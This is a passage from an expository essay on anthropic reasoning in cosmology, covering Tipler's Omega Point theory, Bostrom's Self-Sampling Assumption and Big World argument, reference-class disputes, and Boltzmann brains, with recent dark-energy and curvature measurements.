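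Tipler worked out the details in a book of 1994 as the Omega Point theory, named after an idea of the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. A closed universe stops expanding and falls back towards a "big crunch". If it shrinks at different rates in different directions, the unevenness supplies energy for computers, and they can run faster and faster as the end approaches. Suppose that each calculation takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes one second, then

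1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 seconds

In Tipler's scenario, a computer performs an infinite number of calculations in the finite time before the crunch, and people simulated on it would experience a life without end. This requires signals to be able to cross the whole universe right up to the crunch, so there can be no event horizons (boundaries that signals cannot cross). In the mathematics Tipler uses, a crunch without horizons is a single point, the Omega Point.

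Tipler, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography*, went further and argued that the known laws of physics require this ending. If there are horizons, a result called the Bekenstein bound limits the universe's entropy, or disorder, to a constant times the square of its radius. The radius shrinks to zero in the crunch, so the entropy would have to fall to zero too, which contradicts the second law of thermodynamics. Tipler concluded that there are no horizons. Closed universes that end without horizons are vanishingly rare among the possible ones, so he argued that intelligent life must be present to steer the collapse. Tipler (2007) still defended this view in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*. But the argument assumes a crunch, and without one the laws never conflict. Even if there is a crunch, the conflict might only show that the bound fails in such extreme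 conditions.

### Will the universe recollapse?

When Barrow and Tipler wrote, most cosmologists assumed that the universe's curvature determined its fate, so that a closed universe would recollapse and a flat or open one would expand forever. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion is speeding up, which they attribute to dark energy. The simplest kind is a positive cosmological constant, whose density never changes. With enough of it, even a closed universe expands forever. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) treats the discovery as a refutation of the Omega Point theory, and quotes Ellis's description of Tipler's 1994 book as a "masterpiece of pseudoscience".

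Bostrom treated FAP more charitably in *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*, written with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. They dropped the claim that intelligence must arise and kept the rest as an ordinary empirical hypothesis, the Final Anthropic Hypothesis (FAH), that intelligent information-processing will never die out once it exists. They took this to require that at least one intelligent species survive forever, not just that new species keep replacing extinct ones.

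Ćirković and Bostrom considered the hypothesis refuted for a single universe. Under a positive cosmological constant, the expansion becomes exponential, and everything beyond our supercluster of galaxies eventually moves out of reach. Any surviving civilisation would then have a limited supply of energy and could process only a finite amount of information. In some theories, however, our universe is one bubble among many, and they allowed that a civilisation might escape to a younger bubble, perhaps through a wormhole. They presented this as an extension of FAP because they mistakenly thought Barrow and Tipler had discussed the principle without mentioning other universes. The closing lines that Gardner quotes extend life's control to "all universes whose existence is logically possible".

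The escape route raises the question of why nobody from an older bubble has come here. Their answer is that new bubbles may form faster than civilisations can colonise them. As stated, this condition is too weak, because it would hold even if civilisations colonised nine bubbles for every ten that formed, and most bubbles would then have visitors. For the answer to work, colonisation must fall so far behind bubble formation that the share of colonised bubbles shrinks towards zero.

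Their refutation depends on dark energy being constant, and recent measurements make this less certain. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, reconstructed the history of cosmic expansion with the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). Combined with measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe, their data favour dark energy that changes over time, at a significance of 2.7 sigma, or 3.2 sigma when observations of exploding stars are included. Chance alone produces a 3-sigma result about once in 370 cases, and physicists usually want 5 sigma to announce a discovery. The evidence is also mixed, because the team's new measurements of the distant universe, taken alone, agree very well with a cosmological constant and differ by about 2 sigma from the changing model's predictions.

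Changing dark energy does not have to end in a crunch, because the data cover the past and predictions of the future depend on the model. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) combines a cosmological constant with a hypothetical light particle, the axion. In the best fit to recent data, the constant is negative and the universe eventually collapses. In *Crunching, Bouncing, and Cyclical Cosmologies from Dark Sector Interactions* (2026), dark energy gradually turns into dark matter, and even a flat universe can recollapse if the dark energy becomes negative. A small change in the strength of this interaction can change the outcome, from eternal expansion at 0.724 to recollapse at 0.728.

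The evidence on curvature is less favourable to Tipler. According to *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026), most measurements show no robust sign that space is curved. The exception is an older analysis of data from the Planck satellite, which favoured a closed universe at more than 3 sigma. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) notes that newer data mildly favour an open one. In *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), the DESI data alone fit a flat universe, but adding data on radiation from the early universe gives a preference of about 2.4 sigma for an open one. This preference falls below 2 sigma when the radiation data are treated differently, and it disappears if dark energy may change over time.

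No measurement can show that space is exactly flat, so a very slightly closed universe remains possible. But the Omega Point theory needs both closed space and a universe that recollapses. There is no good evidence for the first, and only a few speculative models support the second. FAH does not need closed space, so the possibility that dark energy changes helps it slightly more. Because dark energy may not be constant, Ćirković and Bostrom can no longer rule out survival within one universe by citing a cosmological constant alone. Even if the universe did recollapse, defenders of FAH would still have to explain how any machine could complete an infinite number of calculations before the end.

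## Why Bostrom found even the sound principles too weak

Bostrom's main complaint in *Anthropic Principles* is that Carter's weak and strong anthropic principles (WAP and SAP) cannot explain how astronomers test theories of a very large universe.

### The Big World argument

The argument assumes that the world is very large, and perhaps infinite. Most multiverse theories imply this, and so does ordinary big bang cosmology if space is flat or open and has the simplest overall shape, though measurements of curvature have not settled the matter. The argument also assumes that random processes can produce almost anything, given enough attempts. A black hole slowly evaporates by emitting random particles, called Hawking radiation. These particles have a tiny chance of forming a boot, a computer or a human brain in some particular state. Random collisions in a cloud of gas could do the same.

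Bostrom also assumes that what people experience depends only on the state of their brains. A brain that came out of a black hole in the same state as an astronomer's would have the experience of reading an instrument, even if there was no instrument there. He calls such beings freak observers.

If each random event has a chance p of producing a given observation, the chance that n independent events produce it at least once is

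1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This approaches 1 as n grows, however small p is. Bostrom defines a Big World as one so large and random that every possible human observation very probably occurs somewhere in it.

Now let B be the proposition that we live in a Big World, T a theory compatible with B, and E the evidence that someone makes a certain observation. By Bayes' rule,

P(T | E and B) = P(T | B) × P(E | T and B) / P(E | B)

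In a Big World, someone almost certainly makes the observation whether or not T is true. The numerator and denominator of the fraction are therefore both close to 1, so E barely changes the probability of T.

Bostrom's example is the cosmic background radiation, which is left over from the early universe and has a temperature of about 2.7 K. Suppose theory T₁ puts the temperature at 2.7 K and theory T₂ puts it at 3.1 K. Both imply a Big World, so even if T₂ is true, some freak observers will seem to measure 2.7 K. It is therefore practically certain on both theories that someone observes 2.7 K, and the fact that someone does gives no reason to prefer T₁.

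This goes further than the point, due to the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, that scientists can always save a theory from refutation by changing some other assumption. Evidence could still make a theory saved in this way less probable. If Bostrom's argument were sound, evidence could not do even that, and the problem would extend beyond cosmology because T can be a theory about anything. It would also weaken the evidence that we live in a Big World. Bostrom considers this absurd and concludes that the usual account of evidence leaves something out.

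In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002), Bostrom argues that assuming our observations are mostly accurate does not solve the problem, because random processes can also produce whole laboratories with working instruments, or a patch of radiation at an unusual temperature. A Big World therefore contains illusions and also accurate observations of every kind, except perhaps those of very large structures, such as superclusters of galaxies.

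The statistician Radford Neal (2006) points out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the argument does not need exotic physics, such as brains coming out of black holes. Experiments sometimes give wrong results for ordinary reasons, such as faulty instruments, and in a large enough universe somebody will have obtained any given wrong result.

### Why Carter's principles do not help

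Carter's principles exclude only universes, places and times without observers, which is very little in a Big World. Even a universe with constants hostile to life will contain freak observers if it is large enough, so strictly speaking, someone could observe it.

Bostrom accepts the natural reply that hardly any observers live in such universes, but points out that Carter's principles do not mention proportions. Bostrom (2005) illustrates the gap with a theory of 100 universes. Ninety have no observers, nine have a million each, and one has a billion. SAP implies that we are not in one of the ninety, but does not favour any of the other ten. Yet 1 billion of the 1.009 billion observers, or 99.1 per cent, live in the most populous universe, so if the theory is true, we should expect to be there.

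Bostrom concludes that a key shortcoming of Carter's principles was that they were "not probabilistic". This is true of the 1974 definitions but less fair to Carter's 1983 formula for selected probabilities. However, that formula gives no method for finding those probabilities when a theory places observers in many different situations.

### From Gott's principle to the Self-Sampling Assumption

The astrophysicist Richard Gott had come closer in 1993 with his "Copernican anthropic principle". Gott held that the place and time of your birth are special only in so far as you are an intelligent observer. Your position is "picked at random" from those of all intelligent observers, past, present and future, and you "could have been" any of them. Bostrom took from Gott the idea of treating oneself as a random observer. If almost all observers live in universes fit for life, you should expect to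 live in one too, even though a few freak observers do not.

He objected to both quoted phrases. "Picked at random" suggests that something did the picking, as if God threw darts at a map of the cosmos and created a person wherever a dart landed. "Could have been" raises the question of whether you could have been someone else, which a rule about evidence should not have to settle. Bostrom called these minor quibbles. His more serious objection was to Gott's attempt to predict how long humanity will last.

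Bostrom's own rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), avoids both phrases. Under it, one should reason "as if one were a random sample" from all the observers in one's reference class, the group one compares oneself with. The wording is "as if" because the rule is about what to believe and does not require an actual lottery.

Bostrom supports the self-sampling assumption with a thought experiment. A hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells, of which 90 are blue on the outside and 10 are red. You are one of the prisoners and cannot see the outside of your cell. Most people agree that you should be 90 per cent confident that it is blue. If all the prisoners bet on blue, 90 win, whereas about 50 would win by tossing coins. The cells need not have been assigned at random, as long as the prisoners know nothing that bears on which cell is theirs.

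For a theory T and a region R, SSA gives

P(we are in R | T) = observers in R / all observers

where both numbers count only members of the reference class. If R has no observers, the probability is zero. When R is a place or time within one universe, this result is Carter's WAP. When R is a whole universe in an ensemble, it is his SAP as Leslie reads it. If R has a few freak observers, the probability is tiny but not zero, a case that the older principles could not handle. The formula does not cover a theory on which there are no observers anywhere, since it then gives 0/0. To reject that theory we need only the fact that we exist.

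SSA is a provisional rule. Later in the book, in *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom replaces observers with "observer-moments", short stretches of an observer's life, because people can be unsure what time it is as well as who they are. He ends with a formula, the Observation Equation, that gives the probability of a hypothesis for any chosen reference class.

### The radiation example in numbers

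Bostrom returns to the background radiation in *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*. For simplicity, he assumes that the number of observers is finite and that all of them belong to the reference class. He gives no figures, but suppose that there are 10¹⁵ observers on either theory, that all of them measure the radiation, and that a million wrongly get the other theory's temperature because they are freak observers or have faulty instruments.

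| | T₁ (2.7 K) | T₂ (3.1 K) |
|---|---|---|
| Observers who find 2.7 K | almost 10¹⁵ | 10⁶ |
| Probability that someone observes 2.7 K | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that we observe 2.7 K, by SSA | almost 1 | 10⁻⁹ |

If the theories start with equal odds, learning that someone observes 2.7 K leaves the odds equal, but learning that *we* observe it makes them a billion to one in favour of T₁. "We observe 2.7 K" includes indexical information, information about who, where or when one is. It implies that someone observes 2.7 K, but not the reverse. Bostrom argues that we should use the more specific statement, since we should use all the relevant evidence we have.

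### Who belongs in the reference class?

Bostrom never fully defined the reference class, and in some cases the answer depends on whom it includes. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) considers a theory on which intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber us. Suppose there would be 99 of these Jovians for every human. If they belong to our reference class, the theory gives us only a 1 in 100 chance of being human, so the fact that we are human counts strongly against it. If the class contains only humans, that fact is no evidence either way.

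The Doomsday argument raises the same problem. Suppose you are the 60 billionth human and there will be either 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion. If the reference class includes all of them, your position is a thousand times more likely with the smaller total, so you should expect humanity to end sooner than other evidence suggests.

Bostrom replies that the radiation example works with almost any reasonable reference class. It fails only with the narrowest, which contains just those observers whose experiences are indistinguishable from ours. All of them observe 2.7 K on either theory, so the observation cannot favour T₁. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, he shows that a slightly wider class is enough, such as everyone who finds a temperature between 2.6 and 2.8 K. If T₁ is true, nearly all of these observers find 2.7 K, whereas if T₂ is true, they are mostly freak observers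 whose readings are scattered over the whole range.

Bostrom therefore suggests that an application of SSA is more scientifically solid when it works for more reference classes. This is a good defence of the radiation example, but it leaves the question about Jovians unanswered. He accepts that there may be a subjective element in the choice of reference class.

### Is the more specific evidence always better?

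One reviewer of *Anthropic Bias* objected to the rule that the more specific evidence should decide. In the reviewer's example, a demographer reads that three named film stars died this week, infers that three film stars died, and uses that number to estimate the death rate among film stars. The reviewer claims that the deaths of these particular people are independent of the death rate, so relying on the more specific evidence would make the estimate worthless.

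The counterexample fails because a higher death rate makes each star's death more likely. Suppose there are 1,000 stars, and compare a weekly death rate of 3 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 1,000. Exactly three deaths are about 3.7 times as probable at the higher rate. The ratio is the same for the probability that three named stars die and the others live, because naming the stars reduces the probability by the same factor at both rates.

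The reviewer has a better point about consistency. Bostrom had refused to treat "*this* universe is fit for life" as the relevant evidence for a multiverse, even though it is more specific than "some universe is fit for life". He can answer that "this universe" means the one we observe, and that if a multiverse theory is true, almost all observers observe a universe fit for life. But he would then already be treating us as a sample of observers, so his answer cannot be an independent argument for SSA.

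### Neal's alternative

Neal accepts that we should use all our evidence but thinks we can do so without SSA. He argues that the choice of a reference class, unlike a prior probability, doesn't reflect a belief about the world, so it should not affect what we believe about the facts. He proposes that each person instead use the evidence that *someone* exists with exactly their memories, including trivial details.

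This gives the same answer in the radiation example. Let ε be the very small chance that an observer who finds 2.7 K has exactly your memories. The chance that someone has them is about 10¹⁵ × ε if T₁ is true and 10⁶ × ε if T₂ is true, a ratio of a billion to one.

The method works only if the chance that somebody has your exact memories is well below 1 on both theories. In a Big World as Bostrom defines it, somebody almost certainly has them on either theory, so the ratio of the two chances returns to 1. Neal knows this and confines his solution to smaller universes, because he distrusts conclusions that rest on fantastic assumptions. He shows that we can reason about a merely very large universe without SSA, but he does not solve the problem Bostrom posed.

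Neal's method also usually gives the same results as SSA combined with the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which your existence is evidence that there are many observers. If C is the number of observers in your reference class and D is the number with your evidence, SIA multiplies a theory's probability by C and SSA multiplies it by D/C. Together they multiply it by D, so the choice of reference class doesn't affect the result.

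Bostrom rejects SIA because it would make philosophers presumptuous. In Neal's version of the case, one theory predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other predicts ten. A believer in SIA would favour the first by a trillion to one, and almost no experiment would change their mind. Neal replies that our intuitions are unreliable when theories differ in the size of the universe. He may be right, but the same unreliability is a reason to be careful with intuitions about Big Worlds.

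### Are we typical?

In *Are We Typical?* (2007), the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki reject treating ourselves as a random sample. They argue that we know we exist, but have no evidence that any process selected us from a larger group. They call reasoning as if we had been selected this way the "selection fallacy". They also use the Jovian example, and find it absurd to conclude without looking that Jupiter is uninhabited just because we would otherwise be untypical.

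The charge of fallacy applies better to Gott's wording than to SSA, which does not assume a selection process. The prisoners in Bostrom's dungeon should be 90 per cent confident of blue even if nobody assigned them to their cells. The Jovian example is harder to answer, but *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) answers it by adding SIA. A theory with 100 times as many observers then starts with 100 times the probability, which cancels the penalty for making humans rare. Bostrom rejects SIA, so he would have to leave the Jovians out of our reference class instead.

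*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that we can check whether we are typical, for example by comparing our countries of birth with other people's. But such comparisons only show that we are fairly typical humans, which Hartle and Srednicki can accept.

The main disagreement is about what our evidence is. Hartle and Srednicki imagine a universe that passes through many cycles, each either red or blue. Observers have a chance p of existing in any given cycle. On one theory all the cycles are red, and on the other only some are. We observe red. They take our evidence to be that observers exist in at least one red cycle, which has the probability

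1 − (1 − p)ᴿ

where R is the number of red cycles. If R is large on both theories, both probabilities are close to 1. Observing red is then no evidence for the all-red theory, even if the other theory makes almost every cycle blue. This is the Big World argument again, except that Hartle and Srednicki accept the conclusion that Bostrom considers absurd.

In *Typicality Defended* (2007), the physicist Don Page replies that the probabilities a theory gives to all possible sets of data should add up to 1. In a universe with many red and many blue cycles, the probabilities that someone observes red and that someone observes blue add up to almost 2. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) uses a similar argument to show that Hartle and Srednicki's formula cannot be the probability that *we* observe red. The formula is correct for "someone observes red", so Page's reply supports Bostrom's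 distinction between the two kinds of evidence. The reply does not prove that we should consider ourselves equally likely to be any of the observers, which SSA also requires.

The physicist Sean Carroll takes an intermediate position in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017). He proposes that we assume we are typical only among observers who share our data. Since we know we are not Jovians, our being human is then no evidence about whether Jovians exist. But if the reference class contains only observers with exactly our data, it is the same narrow class that Bostrom showed to be useless for the radiation example.

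### When freak observers are the majority

Bostrom's solution assumes that freak observers are a small minority. An older theory shows why this assumption matters. In 1895 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole is in a state of maximum disorder, and that we live in a region that became orderly by chance. Small orderly regions would be far more common than large ones, so most observers would be in a region much smaller than the one we see. Bostrom uses SSA to turn this familiar objection into strong evidence against Boltzmann's theory.

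Physicists now call freak observers "Boltzmann brains", and many worry that modern cosmology predicts too many of them. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) explains that ordinary observers live fairly early in a universe's expansion, while random fluctuations could go on producing brains for ever. A simple count would then give a finite number of ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains.

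This would undo Bostrom's solution. If each theory in the radiation example included an extra 10³⁰ Boltzmann brains, and one in a thousand of them seemed to find 2.7 K whatever the true temperature was, then about 1 in 1,000 of all observers would find 2.7 K on both theories. SSA would no longer favour T₁. Bostrom had said that freak observers must be a small fraction of all observers, but he took it for granted that this is true of our universe.

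SSA also runs into difficulty in an infinite world, because if infinitely many observers measure 2.7 K and infinitely many do not, the fraction that SSA uses is undefined. Cosmologists call the general difficulty of comparing infinite numbers the measure problem. Bostrom left the infinite case aside, suggesting only that one might use the density of observers in space. This is a serious gap, because the possibility of an infinite world was his main reason for thinking that ordinary principles fail.

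Many physicists reject theories that predict a majority of Boltzmann brains. *Realism about the external world* (2026) summarises the usual reason, which Carroll calls cognitive instability. If we are probably Boltzmann brains, our memories of the evidence for the theory are probably false, so nobody could reasonably accept the theory on that evidence. This does not show that the theory is false.

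Others question whether the brains are in the majority. *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) argues that they are exponentially rarer than ordinary observers if one describes the universe in coordinates that expand with it. But if the count depends on the description, anyone applying SSA needs a reason to prefer one description to another.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the number of Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a theory. It claims that even in a universe without any, we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains unless we started with some assumption about which patterns to expect in the world. If this is right, our confidence that we are ordinary observers comes from such an assumption and not from counting observers. SSA would then contribute less to justifying that confidence than Bostrom thought.

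### Carter's statement of 2004

In his 2004 talk, Carter stated the anthropic principle in a form very close to SSA. He said that within any given theory, we should spread the prior probability of our own situation evenly over all observers sufficiently comparable with ourselves. He applied this within one model of the universe in his weak version, and across an ensemble of models with different constants in his strong version.

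Carter contrasted this with two other rules. The "autocentric principle" gives all the prior probability to the position we occupy. The "ubiquity principle" spreads it evenly over space and time, including places without observers. In his view, when Dirac and Dicke debated gravity, Dirac tacitly relied on the ubiquity principle and Dicke on the anthropic one.

Carter, like Bostrom, left open the question about the reference class. He asked whether someone like Dirac should count for more than a child who dies before learning to count, and said that answering this would require a more precise "microanthropic principle". Both thought that such details made little difference to the main scientific applications.

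The talk came two years after *Anthropic Bias* and cites it, so it is weak evidence of what Carter meant in 1974, even though Carter presented the view in it as his original meaning. Leslie had already credited Carter with the Doomsday argument, which is better evidence because that argument depends on SSA or something like it. Bostrom also described SSA, in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, as an explication of Carter's principle in its original spirit. SSA therefore makes explicit a rule that Carter was already using, although his 1974 definitions do not include it.

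Carter and Bostrom differ more over Bostrom's final theory. Carter accepted the Doomsday argument and called its conclusion "rather obvious". Bostrom's theory uses observer-moments, which allows people at different times to use different reference classes. They can therefore reject the Doomsday argument and still learn the temperature of the background radiation.
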